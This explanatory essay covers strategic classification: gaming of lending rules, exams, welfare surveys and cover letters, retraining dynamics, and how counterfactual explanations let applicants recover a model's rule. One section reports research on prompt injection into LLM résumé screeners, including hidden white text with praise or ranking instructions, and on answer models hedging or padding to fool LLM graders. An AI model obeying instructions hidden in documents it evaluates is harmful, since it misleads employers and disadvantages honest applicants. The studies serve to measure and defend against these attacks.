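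When costs are separable, people get in if they can reach the easiest set of features that the rule approves. Whether the rule also approves harder sets doesn't affect who gets in. The operator can therefore approve everything above a certain level of difficulty, and only has to find the right cutoff. For each possible cutoff, the algorithm uses past cases with known outcomes to work out who could have reached it and count the errors. It keeps the cutoff with the fewest. For the simple lender, it would test a cutoff of 65 by treating everyone with a true *x* of 55 or more as approved, and find 5% errors. At 70, it would find none.

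This rule weights features by how hard they are to fake and uses past outcomes only to set the cutoff, so it stays fast even when the true outcome depends on the features in a complicated way. But the rule is guaranteed only to come close to the strategic maximum, which may be low. If the most informative features take no effort to fake, no rule can use them.

Hardt and colleagues proved that getting close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard for general cost functions. This means that no known algorithm is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists think none exists. The result holds even if the operator knows everyone's true outcome. Approving one set of features lets in everyone who finds it worthwhile to change their data to match, including some who should be refused. These groups overlap, so the operator can't judge each approval separately. In an intermediate case, the cost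 is the minimum of several separable costs, as when an applicant can choose between several ways of faking. The algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of ways.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes finding the best overall rule as intractable and considers rules that are only locally optimal. These are worst-case results, so a particular lender's problem may be much easier.

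### When only some people can move

Now suppose that only half the applicants can fake their *x*, and that ability to fake is unrelated to creditworthiness. The others may lack the money or contacts, or be unwilling to lie. The lender can't tell the two groups apart.

At a cutoff of 60, the lender wrongly approves everyone between 50 and 60 who can fake, which is 5% of all applicants. At 70, it wrongly refuses everyone between 60 and 70 who can't fake, which is also 5%. At 65, it wrongly approves 2.5% and wrongly refuses 2.5%. Every cutoff from 60 to 70 produces a total of 5% errors, and cutoffs outside that range produce more. Raising the cutoff within that range therefore replaces errors that benefit applicants with an equal number that harm them.

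Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this for two groups, one of which has lower manipulation costs. Any sensible cutoff wrongly approves people only from the low-cost group and wrongly refuses people only from the high-cost group. If the groups are the same size, their features are evenly spread, both kinds of error matter equally and costs rise at a constant rate, every cutoff in the relevant range produces the same number of errors. If costs instead rise at an increasing rate, the lender does best with the highest cutoff in the range, where all the errors fall on the high-cost group.

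The lender could reduce its errors by leaving some decisions to chance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) studies rules that can give each person a probability of approval. Suppose the lender approves everyone at 70 or above, and gives an applicant between 60 and 70 slightly less than a 10% chance for each point above 60. Faking a point costs an applicant a tenth of the value of a loan but raises the chance of approval by slightly less than a tenth, so nobody below 60 gains by faking. Qualified applicants who can fake find it just worth the cost to reach 70. Those who can't fake get a loan about half the time. The errors fall from 5% to about 2.5%, if applicants value a 50% chance of a loan half as much as a certain loan. But two applicants with the same figure may get different answers, which the lender would find hard to justify to the one it rejected.

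### Unequal costs and lost information

The lender cannot tell whether a report of 65 means a true 65 or a true 55. The more a decision depends on the data, the more people manipulate the data, and the less the data reveal. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik have studied this loss of information. Their paper *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) examines what a decision-maker can do about it. An earlier paper of theirs, as Hu and colleagues describe it, distinguishes how people would behave if no decision depended on their behavior from their ability to game the decision.

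A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose the lender wants to predict an amount equal to *x*, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It multiplies the reported figure by a weight *w*. Faking becomes more expensive the more of it people do, so an applicant with gaming ability *g* inflates the figure by *w* × *g*. Gaming ability also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to *x*. The lender can subtract the average inflation, but it doesn't know who inflated by more than the average. Its mean squared error is

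(1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to real differences between applicants. The second is the loss from gaming, which grows quickly as the weight rises because people fake more and each faked point counts for more.

| How the lender sets the weight | Weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the figure | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fits the rule to clean data from before anyone gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
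| Refits to manipulated data until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Allows for people's response in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A lender that uses the weight from clean data does no better than one that ignores the figure. The best weight, 0.59, is also hard to maintain, because people game less once they have adjusted to it, and the weight that best fits the new data is 0.74. If the lender then raises the weight, people will game more. Frankel and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker should commit in advance to giving the data less weight than seems justified.

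### Who pays for accuracy

The lender in these examples cares only about its own errors. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) also measures the burden a rule places on the people subject to it. This "social burden" is the least a qualified person would have to spend to be approved, averaged over all qualified people.

If everyone can fake a point for a tenth of a loan's value, the social burden is zero at a cutoff of 60, because every qualified applicant already meets it. The burden per qualified applicant is about 3% of a loan's value at 65 and 12.5% at 70. As the cutoff rises from 60 to 65 to 70, the lender's errors fall from 10% to 5% to zero. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, any gain in accuracy over the cutoff that ignores gaming increases the social burden.

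They argue that the right cutoff will usually lie between the two extremes. Their example is an aid organisation that uses a predictive system after a natural disaster. The people who most need help may find it very hard to change their features, so a strict cutoff would be cruel. But the organisation has limited supplies, and a lenient cutoff would let people who game the system take some of them.

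The burden is heavier for people with higher costs. Suppose that half the applicants, group A, still pay a tenth of a loan per point, and the other half, group B, pay a fifth. At a cutoff of 70, the social burden is 12.5% of a loan in group A and 25% in group B. Costs can differ because of wealth as well as prices. Hu and colleagues point out that the same sum of money matters more to a poor person, so in their model the same charge in dollars is a higher cost for that person.

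*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* measures what qualified people actually spend, rather than what they would have to spend to be accepted. This measure can make a group seem better off because some of its qualified members have given up. In group B, qualified applicants who score between 60 and 65 can't afford to reach 70, so they spend nothing and the lender refuses them. Counting them, spending averages about 6% of a loan per qualified applicant in group B, compared with 12.5% in group A.

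Subsidizing the high-cost group can also leave it worse off. Suppose the lender starts with a cutoff of 65, which makes no errors in group B but wrongly approves group A applicants between 55 and 60. If it then pays half of group B's costs, both groups face the same cost, and the lender can eliminate its errors by raising the cutoff to 70. But a group B applicant at 64, who used to pay a fifth of a loan to gain one point, now pays three-fifths to gain six. One at 67, who used to pay nothing, now pays three-tenths. Nobody in group B is better off, and group A is worse off too. Hu and colleagues give an example with more realistic cost curves in which the subsidy even causes the lender to refuse some qualified members of the subsidized group. A lender could avoid this by promising not to raise the cutoff.

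Milli and colleagues also looked at a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Among people who repaid their debts, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so more of them would need to raise their scores to pass a given cutoff. The gap in social burden between the groups grew as the cutoff rose, however hard the researchers assumed it was to gain a point. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the researchers didn't measure how hard it is to raise a score or how many people try. The study shows who would bear the burden if lenders raised their cutoffs to deter gaming, but not how large that burden would be.

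### Why retraining may not settle

Many operators wait for new data and retrain the system on it instead of trying to predict how people will respond. Suppose the simple lender starts with a cutoff of 60, everyone can add up to 10 points, and each year the lender picks the cutoff, in whole points, that would have made the fewest errors on last year's reports. Assume it also learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

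In the first year, ten applicants in every hundred fake their way to exactly 60, the cutoff, and they all default. The lender raises the cutoff to 61, which would have kept them out and lost only one good borrower. Applicants then fake their way to 61, and the pattern repeats until the cutoff reaches 65. At that point, five of the ten who fake their way to the cutoff default and five repay. Moving to 66 would have lost more good borrowers than bad ones, so the lender stops at 65 after five years, with 5% of its decisions still wrong, and never discovers that a cutoff of 70 would make no errors.

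Even the cutoff of 65 may not last. Everyone between 55 and 65 now reports 65, so the lender sees no reports between the two. A cutoff of 56 would have approved exactly the same people on last year's data. If the software happens to set the cutoff at 56, applicants from 46 upwards will get loans, and the cutoff will start rising again.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of this process. They call a prediction performative if using it changes what it is trying to predict. If θ stands for the numbers that define a rule, such as its weights, and D(θ) for the data that people produce when that rule is in force, then retraining means choosing

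θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(current))

where loss is a measure of prediction error. A rule is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same rule. It is performatively optimal if no other rule would have a lower loss on the data that the other rule would itself produce. The lender's cutoff of 65 is stable, provided the software keeps the current cutoff when there is a tie. The cutoff of 70 is stable and also optimal, but the lender's yearly adjustments stop before they get there.

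Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable rule under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, so that small changes in the rule or the data have small effects. It must be strongly convex, which means roughly that it has a single lowest point and curves upwards around it. And people must not react too strongly. They measure the reaction by a number ε, defined by

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

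The distance between two sets of data is the least shifting needed to turn one into the other. The formal requirement is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can move, by this distance, per unit change in the rule, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the loss's slope can change. Each round of retraining then shrinks the gap between the current rule and the stable one by at least a fixed proportion. Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal rules are close to each other under similar conditions. If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

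The lender with the weight *w* shows how this can happen. If gaming ability has a variance of *v*, the weight that best fits the data produced under *w* is 1/(1 + *vw*²). With *v* = 1, repeated retraining settles at 0.68. If people differ much more in gaming ability, with *v* = 9, a weight that starts at 1 moves to 0.10, then 0.92, then 0.12, and eventually alternates between 0.87 and 0.13. When the weight is high, gaming makes the data less reliable, so the lender cuts the weight. People then game less, the data look reliable again, and the lender raises the weight. In this example, retraining settles only if *v* is no more than 4.

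The theorem doesn't cover the simple lender's cutoff, because a count of errors isn't smooth and an applicant can jump 10 points when the cutoff moves by one. Many real systems make yes-or-no decisions like this. Even when an operator's scoring formula meets the theorem's conditions, applicants can still react strongly, because they respond to the cutoff as well as to the formula.

### How well the assumptions hold

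Hardt and colleagues assume that people know the rule exactly. People who don't know it have to guess, and may change the wrong feature or change the right one by the wrong amount. Knowledge of the rule also spreads over time. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given rule always produces the same data, which can't be right while people are still learning how the rule works.

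The model also assumes that people calculate their best response and carry it out. Milli and colleagues make this assumption but say it is unlikely to hold in practice. If a lender raises its cutoff to allow for gaming and the gaming doesn't happen, the lender makes errors. The table shows the simple lender's errors when applicants are actually willing to add 0, 5 or 10 points.

| Cutoff | Nobody adds points | People add up to 5 | People add up to 10 |
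|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 5% wrongly approved | 10% wrongly approved |
| 65 | 5% wrongly refused | 0% | 5% wrongly approved |
| 70 | 10% wrongly refused | 5% wrongly refused | 0% |

Raising the cutoff to counter gaming that never happens is as inaccurate as ignoring gaming that does, and it wrongly rejects honest, qualified people. The cutoff of 65 makes some errors whether people are fully honest or fully strategic, but it is never wrong more than 5% of the time. Milli and colleagues suggest that an operator could start with the cutoff that ignores gaming and raise it gradually as people learn to game the system. This seems sensible when gaming spreads slowly, though the operator would need some way to tell how far it has spread.

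Brückner and Scheffer trained spam filters on some of the oldest messages in four collections of real mail and tested them on later ones, so the changes in the spam were ones that spammers had actually made. Their best Stackelberg filter, which assumes the spammer has seen the rule, did significantly better than a standard filter in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. But a filter that assumed both sides moved at the same time did about as well as the Stackelberg filter, with better results in 14 comparisons and worse in 16. Planning for an opponent clearly helped, but the tests don't show that it helps to assume the opponent has seen the rule. The gains were smallest in a collection that covered only a few months, and they shrank as the filters were trained on more mail. The spammers were also responding to the filters in use at the time, and had never seen the ones in the study.

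An operator must also know how much of a burden it is for people to fake each input, which it would normally have to estimate from data. Hardt and colleagues tested what happens when the estimate is wrong, using 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They used their own judgement to set the burden of each change, rating it high for removing a web link, because the link is often the point of the spam, and low for adding words. They built their rule on one set of ratings and let simulated spammers respond according to another. The rule still did better than a standard classifier, even with only a little gaming. This result is encouraging for moderate errors in the estimate, but the simulated spammers always responded optimally, so the test doesn't show how the rule would perform with people who don't.

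Perdomo and colleagues avoid some of these assumptions by not modelling individual choices. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains, they assume that people's features respond smoothly to the rule, and leave out what people want and the effort or money they spend to change their features. Their theory therefore covers unplanned responses, such as a borrower defaulting because a bad score led to a high interest rate. But a lender can't use the theory to predict how much people will change their features in response to an untried cutoff. That requires either an experiment or a model of the effort and money those changes take.

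The basic model treats each person's decision as separate from everyone else's. This fits a lender that approves everyone above a fixed cutoff, but not one that can make only 40 loans and gives them to the applicants with the highest figures. If everyone between 55 and 60 adds ten points and nobody else does, they end up between 65 and 70 and take the loans of everyone between 60 and 65. An applicant at 62 who would have got a loan without faking now has to fake too, and how much she has to add depends on what her rivals do. University places and jobs often work this way. One person can also make faking easier for everybody by finding an easier way to fake a feature and posting it online.

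## Recorded cases of gaming and how common it is

In the models above, people know the decision rule and respond to it exactly. In most of the cases researchers have measured, people altered their data even though nobody had published the rule. The measurements come from a welfare survey, school exams and job applications. Each relied on something unusual in the data that let researchers detect alterations that an operator normally can't see.

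### Televisions in Indonesia

Indonesia can't easily choose welfare recipients by income, because many people work informally and have no income records. So every three or four years, the government sends interviewers door to door to ask poorer households what they own, and a formula predicts each household's income from the answers. Anyone can see the questions, but only a few officials in Jakarta know the formula.

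*The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment built into the 2015 census, which covered 25 million households. The questionnaire asked about flat-screen televisions in randomly chosen provinces and about the number of rooms in the house in the others. A second random split determined whether it asked about SIM cards or toilets. The census couldn't show whether people lied about televisions, since there were no answers from the other provinces to compare. The researchers therefore used a separate national sample survey, about six months later, that asked about all four items in every province.

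Households were 1.7 percentage points less likely to tell the survey that they owned a flat-screen television if the census had asked about televisions. Only about 11% of households reported owning one, so this was a drop of about 15%. Retailers' figures showed no fall in sales, and sales would have had to fall by 61% to explain the survey answers. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that at least 96% of the drop was misreporting. This makes sense, because putting a television under a cloth when the interviewer arrives is much easier than doing without one. Windows are harder to hide, and when England and Scotland taxed them in the 18th and 19th centuries, many owners boarded them up.

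The other three questions showed no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that rooms and toilets are hard to hide from someone walking through the house, and that SIM cards are too common to be a sign of wealth. A year later, the effect on televisions had disappeared too.

The households that hid their televisions gained nothing. The survey played no part in choosing who got benefits, and the government left all the added questions out of its final formula. The false answers could still do harm, because Indonesia uses the survey to calculate poverty rates and governments usually fit formulas of this kind to survey data. Unlike the simple lender, which started with clean records from past borrowers, a government that fitted its next formula to this survey would start with data that already contained false answers.

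### Exam scores in New York

In New York, teachers who graded the Regents, the exams high school students had to pass to graduate, altered some of the scores. The exams had important cutoffs at 55 and 65 points out of 100, and for years they were graded by teachers at the student's own school. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied 1.6 million of these exams, taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010.

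The number of exams at each score should change smoothly from one score to the next, but there were too few just below each cutoff and too many at or just above it. The researchers estimated how many exams belonged at each score near the cutoff by fitting a smooth curve to the scores further away. On average, the number missing below the cutoff matched the surplus at or above it, as would be expected if teachers had moved exams across the cutoff.

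By this estimate, teachers inflated 43.9% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short. The inflated scores made up 5.7% of all the exams, or roughly 93,000. Students couldn't have caused the spike by aiming for a bare pass, because only graders had the charts that convert raw points into final scores. The state had required teachers to regrade math and science exams that scored between 60 and 64, which gave them an opportunity to raise those scores. When the state ordered schools to stop regrading in 2011, manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading.

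Dee and colleagues found that the amount of score inflation within a school depended on which teachers graded the exam. They think many teachers inflated scores to spare students the consequences of failing. Bonuses and school ratings don't seem to explain the inflation.

Inflating a student's score raised their chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points, though it taught them nothing. It also lowered their chance of taking the exams needed for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, probably because some students moved on without learning the basics instead of failing and repeating the course. Passing the exam predicted graduation partly because the school required a pass to graduate, so an analyst who tested the exam by checking whether students who passed went on to graduate would have been falsely reassured.

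### Cover letters after writing became cheap

Employers can learn something from a tailored cover letter even if they don't believe its claims. Writing one takes time, and workers who suit the job have more reason to spend that time or can write the letter more easily. Generative AI removed most of that effort.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) analyzes 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024. Employers post short jobs on the site, and workers apply with a price and a short letter. A language model rated how closely each letter addressed the job. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average asking price was about $149. Tailored letters also reflected more effort, which predicted whether the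 worker would finish the job.

After workers adopted AI, employers paid much less attention to how well a cover letter was tailored to the job, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the work. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort. The average job received 63 applications, up from 29.

*Making Talk Cheap* also estimates that if letters carried no information, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation based on data from before ChatGPT, not from observed hiring. The simulated employers end up slightly better off because wages fall by 5%, so capable workers bear most of the loss. In the real data, the share of jobs completed was almost the same after ChatGPT as before.

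*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website over eight months of 2023, using records of who clicked on the AI tool. After the tool launched in April, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who still wrote their own lost some of the benefit of doing so. Employers gave more weight to workers' past ratings, which are harder to fake but put newcomers at a disadvantage. GPT-4, which could also write letters, came out a month before the tool, so the tool may not have caused the whole change.

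It is less clear that workers gained anything. Cui and colleagues estimate that access to the tool raised the chance of a reply by 5.2%, but this estimate depends on their assumptions. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters.

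Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the employer thinks it is measuring. A worker who uses AI to describe her real experience clearly may be correcting a bad impression. But if the employer uses a tailored letter as a proxy for diligence, the tool improves the letter without making her more diligent, which fits the definition of gaming even if she means no harm. In the earlier model's terms, manipulation now takes almost no effort, and employers have responded by giving the letters less weight. They may have to find a proxy that takes more effort. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an article from her business school, Tuck, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest.

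### Résumés aimed at a language model

Some employers now use a language model to read and rank résumés. Applicants can try to influence the ranking by adding text that makes no claim about their experience, sometimes in white letters that a human reader won't see. This is a form of prompt injection, which means putting text into a model's input to change what the model does.

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injection on invented résumés for an IT support job. They had two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the older GPT-4o-mini, rank ten résumés at a time. Some résumés contained an added sentence that praised the candidate or told the model how to rank them. The table shows how many places a résumé rose on average when it was the only one with such a sentence.

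| Applicants in the pool | Who added the sentence | DeepSeek, praise | DeepSeek, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with 5 years' experience | One of them | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Half with 5 years, half with 10 | One with 10 years | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Half with 5 years, half with 10 | One with 5 years | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

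When all the applicants were equally experienced, adding one sentence moved a résumé close to the top of DeepSeek's ranking. With ten applicants, the average starting rank is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. Praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, but the model often followed instructions.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that the trick is less effective on average when applicants differ in quality, which is true in three of the four combinations of model and sentence. The exception is DeepSeek with an instruction, where less experienced applicants rose by 6.5 places. If the model would otherwise have ranked the five more experienced applicants first, the less experienced ones would have started in eighth place on average, so this rise would put them ahead of nearly everyone. An employer using that model could therefore easily interview the wrong person.

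The advantage fell sharply as more applicants used the trick. When DeepSeek ranked equally experienced applicants, the advantage was close to zero once about 80% of the résumés contained the sentence. Some of this drop is unavoidable in any ranking, because applicants can move up only by passing others. If eight of ten applicants used the trick and all ranked above the other two, they would gain only one place each on average.

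A small average gain for applicants who game the system can still mean a large loss for an honest applicant. If nine out of ten applicants add the sentence and all outrank the tenth, each gains half a place on average, while the tenth loses 4.5 places. Baxi and colleagues didn't measure what happened to the applicants who added nothing, so the collapse in the average gain doesn't show that widespread gaming is harmless to them.

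In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used real LinkedIn profiles and report success rates above 80% for some kinds of manipulation. The defences they tried also made the models wrongly reject more candidates. They tested only résumés, but they name the peer review of scientific papers as another task that often lacks defences. A reviewer who gives a submitted paper to a language model may also be giving it instructions that the author hid in the text.

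These laboratory experiments measure how the trick affects the ranking. They don't show how many applicants use it. An employer may also have other software or a person who spots it, and the experiments don't test whether it gets anyone hired.

### Answers checked against a reference

Some attempts to game a system with text fail. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) studied answer matching, in which one language model grades another's written answer by comparing it with a known correct one. They had models answer more than 3,500 exam questions, most from a set covering many subjects and the rest from a smaller set of hard science questions. The models answered normally and then in three ways that might fool a grader: padding the answer, giving several answers when unsure, or putting the correct answer first and contradicting it later.

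Most of the manipulated answers scored lower than the normal ones. The main exception was with Gemma-2-2B, a very small grading model, which gave some manipulated answers higher scores on the science questions. A few other graders also gave slightly higher scores to answers that hedged between several possibilities.

Hedging also helped less often when graders could only mark an answer right or wrong. Under that format, it turned a failed science answer into a pass in at most 9% of cases. When graders could award part marks, hedging raised the score in 13% to 49% of cases, although normal answers often did better overall.

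A reference answer may protect a grader from gaming, and the lack of one may make a résumé screener vulnerable. This would fit Cofone and Strandburg's point about loose proxies, since a correct answer limits what a grader can reasonably accept, while there are many ways to look like a good IT support specialist. But the two experiments can't confirm this explanation because they tried different tricks. None of the manipulated exam answers told the grader what score to give, and instructions worked best on GPT-4o-mini. Khatore and colleagues also used fixed tricks, and suggest that later tests should use ones that adapt to the grader. Their result is good evidence that padding and hedging don't work on the grader, but weak evidence that a determined cheat would fail.

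### Why the prevalence is hard to measure

Nobody has a general figure for how common gaming is. The available figures measure different things.

| Case | What researchers measured | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York exams, 2004–2010 | Scores that teachers lifted over a cutoff | 5.7% of exams | Inflation that wasn't concentrated near a cutoff |
| Indonesian survey, 2016 | Fall in reported television ownership after the census asked about it | About 15% | Lies told in the census itself |
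| Freelancer.com, 2023 | Letters written with the website's AI tool | 16.8% of letters after its launch | Letters written with ChatGPT or other tools |
| Résumés with text aimed at a model | Effect on ranking only | No share measured | How many applicants do it |

The measured rate of gaming also depends heavily on who is counted. The New York teachers inflated 5.7% of all scores, but 43.9% of those that would have just failed. People near a cutoff have the most to gain, so an average over everybody can make gaming look rare even when it is common among them. The rate for near-miss scores also varied between schools, from 24% near the bottom of the range to almost 60% near the top.

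These methods detect only some kinds of gaming. Dee and colleagues looked for a break in the distribution near the cutoffs, which would not have appeared if teachers had been equally generous to everyone. The Indonesian experiment could detect hidden televisions only because the census included a question about televisions in some provinces but not others. Freelancer.com's records show who used the website's tool but not who pasted in a letter from ChatGPT, and Cui and colleagues note that software for detecting AI writing is unreliable.

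Cases that operators catch are a biased sample too. Suppose 100 of the simple lender's 1,000 applicants fake their *x*. Twenty of them report exactly 60, and the other 80 choose less obvious figures. If the lender's investigators catch 18 of the obvious cases and four of the others, 82% of their 22 cases will involve a report of exactly 60. They would probably conclude that gaming is rare and clumsy, even though 10% of applicants faked their *x* and 80% of those chose less obvious figures.

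Checking a random sample would give a better estimate. If the lender verified 200 randomly chosen applications against bank records, it would expect to find about 20 false ones, and its estimate of the rate would usually fall between 6% and 14%. That range is wide, but the method doesn't depend on applicants faking their figures badly. It requires a reliable record to check against, such as a bank's record of a balance, and there is usually no such record of who wrote a letter.

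Published studies may also be unrepresentative because researchers tend to look for gaming where they already suspect it and where the data can reveal it. High rates in those places don't imply high rates elsewhere, and gaming may still occur where no one has studied it.

### How people game a rule they haven't seen

The New York teachers knew the cutoffs and had the grading instructions, while the Indonesian households had much less information. They knew that the census affected benefits, because the government had held meetings in every village to explain this, and they could guess from the question about televisions that owning one would count against them. Only about 40% of households took part in the census, while the later survey drew its sample from the whole population, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people may have talked to one another about the questions.

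Tips that people share with each other can take the place of official disclosure. Milli and colleagues describe romance authors who traded tips in private groups, and Baxi and colleagues report that some job applicants have begun experimenting with text aimed at screening models. Workers on Freelancer.com didn't need to experiment, because the website built a tool that tailored their cover letters for them.

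Secrecy may still have reduced the damage. The Indonesian households hid something that the final formula ignored, and if they had known the formula, they could have hidden something it counted. But every province had the same secret formula, so the experiment can't show how much more people would have lied if the government had published it. Measuring that requires a case like Colombia's, where the formula for a poverty score became public, or an experiment that varies what people are told, like the one Björkegren and colleagues ran with phone users in Kenya.

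## What users learn when a system is explained

Suppose the simple lender refuses an applicant whose *x* is 55. If the applicant knows that the cutoff is 60, he can get the loan by faking five points, which costs him half the loan's value. If he knows only that the cutoff lies between 55 and 75, and thinks every value equally likely, each point still costs him a tenth of the loan's value but raises his chance of approval by only a twentieth. He then does better not to fake any points, because he would have to pay for points that may not get him the loan.

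When a system uses several features, people can also waste effort on the wrong one, as the Indonesian households did with their televisions. An explanation can prevent both mistakes by showing people which features count, how much each counts, and how far they are from a favorable decision.

### Recovering a rule from one refusal

Suppose another lender uses two features, *a* and *b*. It refuses an applicant with *a* = 40 and *b* = 20, and tells her that the nearest case it would have approved is *a* = 46 and *b* = 28. She doesn't know the scoring formula, but she assumes that it is linear (a weighted sum of the features) and that "nearest" means straight-line distance, which here is √(6² + 8²) = 10.

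The decision boundary of a linear rule with two features is a straight line, and the shortest path from a point to a line meets it at a right angle. Her path is the difference between the two cases, (6, 8). The weights also point at right angles to the boundary, because moving along the boundary leaves the score unchanged. So the weights must be in the ratio 6 to 8, or 3 to 4. The nearest approved case lies on the boundary, which gives the cutoff:

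3 × 46 + 4 × 28 = 250

One explanation has revealed the lender's whole rule, which is to approve anyone for whom 3*a* + 4*b* is at least 250. The lender's software may use weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and a cutoff of 25, but the decisions are the same.

She can now find a cheaper change than the one the explanation suggested. If faking a unit of *a* costs $10 and faking a unit of *b* costs $30, the suggested change from (40, 20) to (46, 28) costs $300. She can gain the 50 points she needs for about $167 by adding 16.7 units of *a* alone. She can also help people who never received an explanation. A friend with 30 units of each scores 210, so he needs another 10 units of *b* or 13.3 of *a*.

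The same reasoning works with 100 features, because a single explanation would then list 100 changes in proportion to the 100 weights. In practice, many explanation methods never suggest changing a feature that the applicant can't change, such as age. The explanation then leaves out the weight on age, but this does little to deter gaming, since applicants can't fake their age by moving money around.

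A lender might also add a safety margin by suggesting a case well inside the approved region, such as (49, 32). The changes are now 9 and 12, still in the ratio 3 to 4, but the applicant would calculate a cutoff of 275 instead of 250. In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) get around this by submitting the suggested case as a new application and asking what would have led to a refusal. With the same margin on the other side, the answer is (43, 24), and the midpoint between (49, 32) and (43, 24) is (46, 28), which is on the boundary. They prove that such a pair always reveals a linear rule exactly. The method requires a service that accepts made-up applications and tells successful applicants what would have led to a refusal, and they acknowledge that the second is uncommon.

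### One feature at a time

Now suppose the lender measures distance by adding up the changes without squaring them. A unit of *b* is worth more points than a unit of *a*, so the smallest total change alters only *b*. The lender tells the applicant that it would have approved her with a *b* of 32.5.

This gives her one certain way to get a loan and one point on the boundary, (40, 32.5). She can also infer that a unit of *b* counts for at least as much as a unit of *a*, but she can't work out the ratio. A lender that ignored *a* and required a *b* of 32.5 would have sent her the same letter, and so would one that required *a* and *b* to total 72.5. So she can't tell whether faking *a* would help.

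*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) proves this difference in general. The nearest approved case reveals the direction of the weights if the distance measure is smooth, as straight-line distance is. If the measure has corners, as the sum of changes does, many sets of weights can fit the same explanation.

The protection weakens when applicants compare letters. Suppose the lender tells a second applicant, who has an *a* of 50 and a *b* of 10, that he needed a *b* of 25. The boundary passes through (40, 32.5) and (50, 25), so *b* falls by 7.5 as *a* rises by 10, which again gives weights in the ratio 3 to 4. With 100 features, recovering the weights would take about 100 letters, sent to applicants who differ enough from one another. That is a lot for one person to collect, but not for an online forum or a broker who fills in applications for a living.

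### Rules that aren't linear

If the boundary is curved, the nearest approved case shows where the boundary is at that point and which way it runs there, but not where it bends. Suppose an insurer accepts people whose blood pressure and weight are both close to normal, and the accepted region forms a circle on a graph of the two. Each explanation gives an outsider a straight line that touches the circle, with all the accepted cases on one side. Four explanations spaced evenly around the circle enclose it in a square whose area is 27% too large. With eight, the error falls to about 5%, and with sixteen to about 1%.

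*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) uses this kind of geometry to relate the number of explanations to the accuracy of the copy. The relation is exact for regions without dents and holds with a certain probability for some neural networks. The number of explanations needed grows quickly with the number of features, because each added feature creates many more directions to cover.

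Someone can also copy a nonlinear rule exactly. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above $30,000, so its boundary is made of flat pieces, and a nearest approved case can reveal the exact figure in one of the tests. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents a method for using such explanations to build an exact copy of a tree, or of a model that combines many trees.

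### Ranking the kinds of disclosure

The table ranks what the two-feature lender could tell the applicant at (40, 20), from least to most useful for gaming.

| What the lender discloses | What she learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rates | Nothing she can act on | Everything about the rule |
| "We use *a* and *b*" | What to change | How much each counts, and how far she has to go |
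| "Your *b* was too low" | A feature that would help | How much of it she needs |
| "You scored 200 and needed 250" | How far she is from a yes | What each feature is worth in points |
| "With a *b* of 32.5 we would have approved you" | One certain way to get a loan | Whether faking *a* would be cheaper |
| "The nearest approved case is (46, 28)" | The whole rule, if it is linear and distance is straight-line | The rest of the boundary, if it is curved |
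| The complete model | The answer to any application she could make | Nothing about the rule |

The order depends on the rule. If a rule has hundreds of features and an irregular boundary, a list of the most important features may be more useful than a single approved case near the applicant.

Another common explanation uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features, to list how far each feature moved the applicant's score from the average. For a linear rule, the entry for *a* is its weight times the difference between the applicant's *a* and the average *a*. If the weight is 3 and the average is 50, an applicant whose *a* is 40 sees an entry of −30, and one whose *a* is 50 sees zero. By comparing their letters, the two can work out both the weight and the average.

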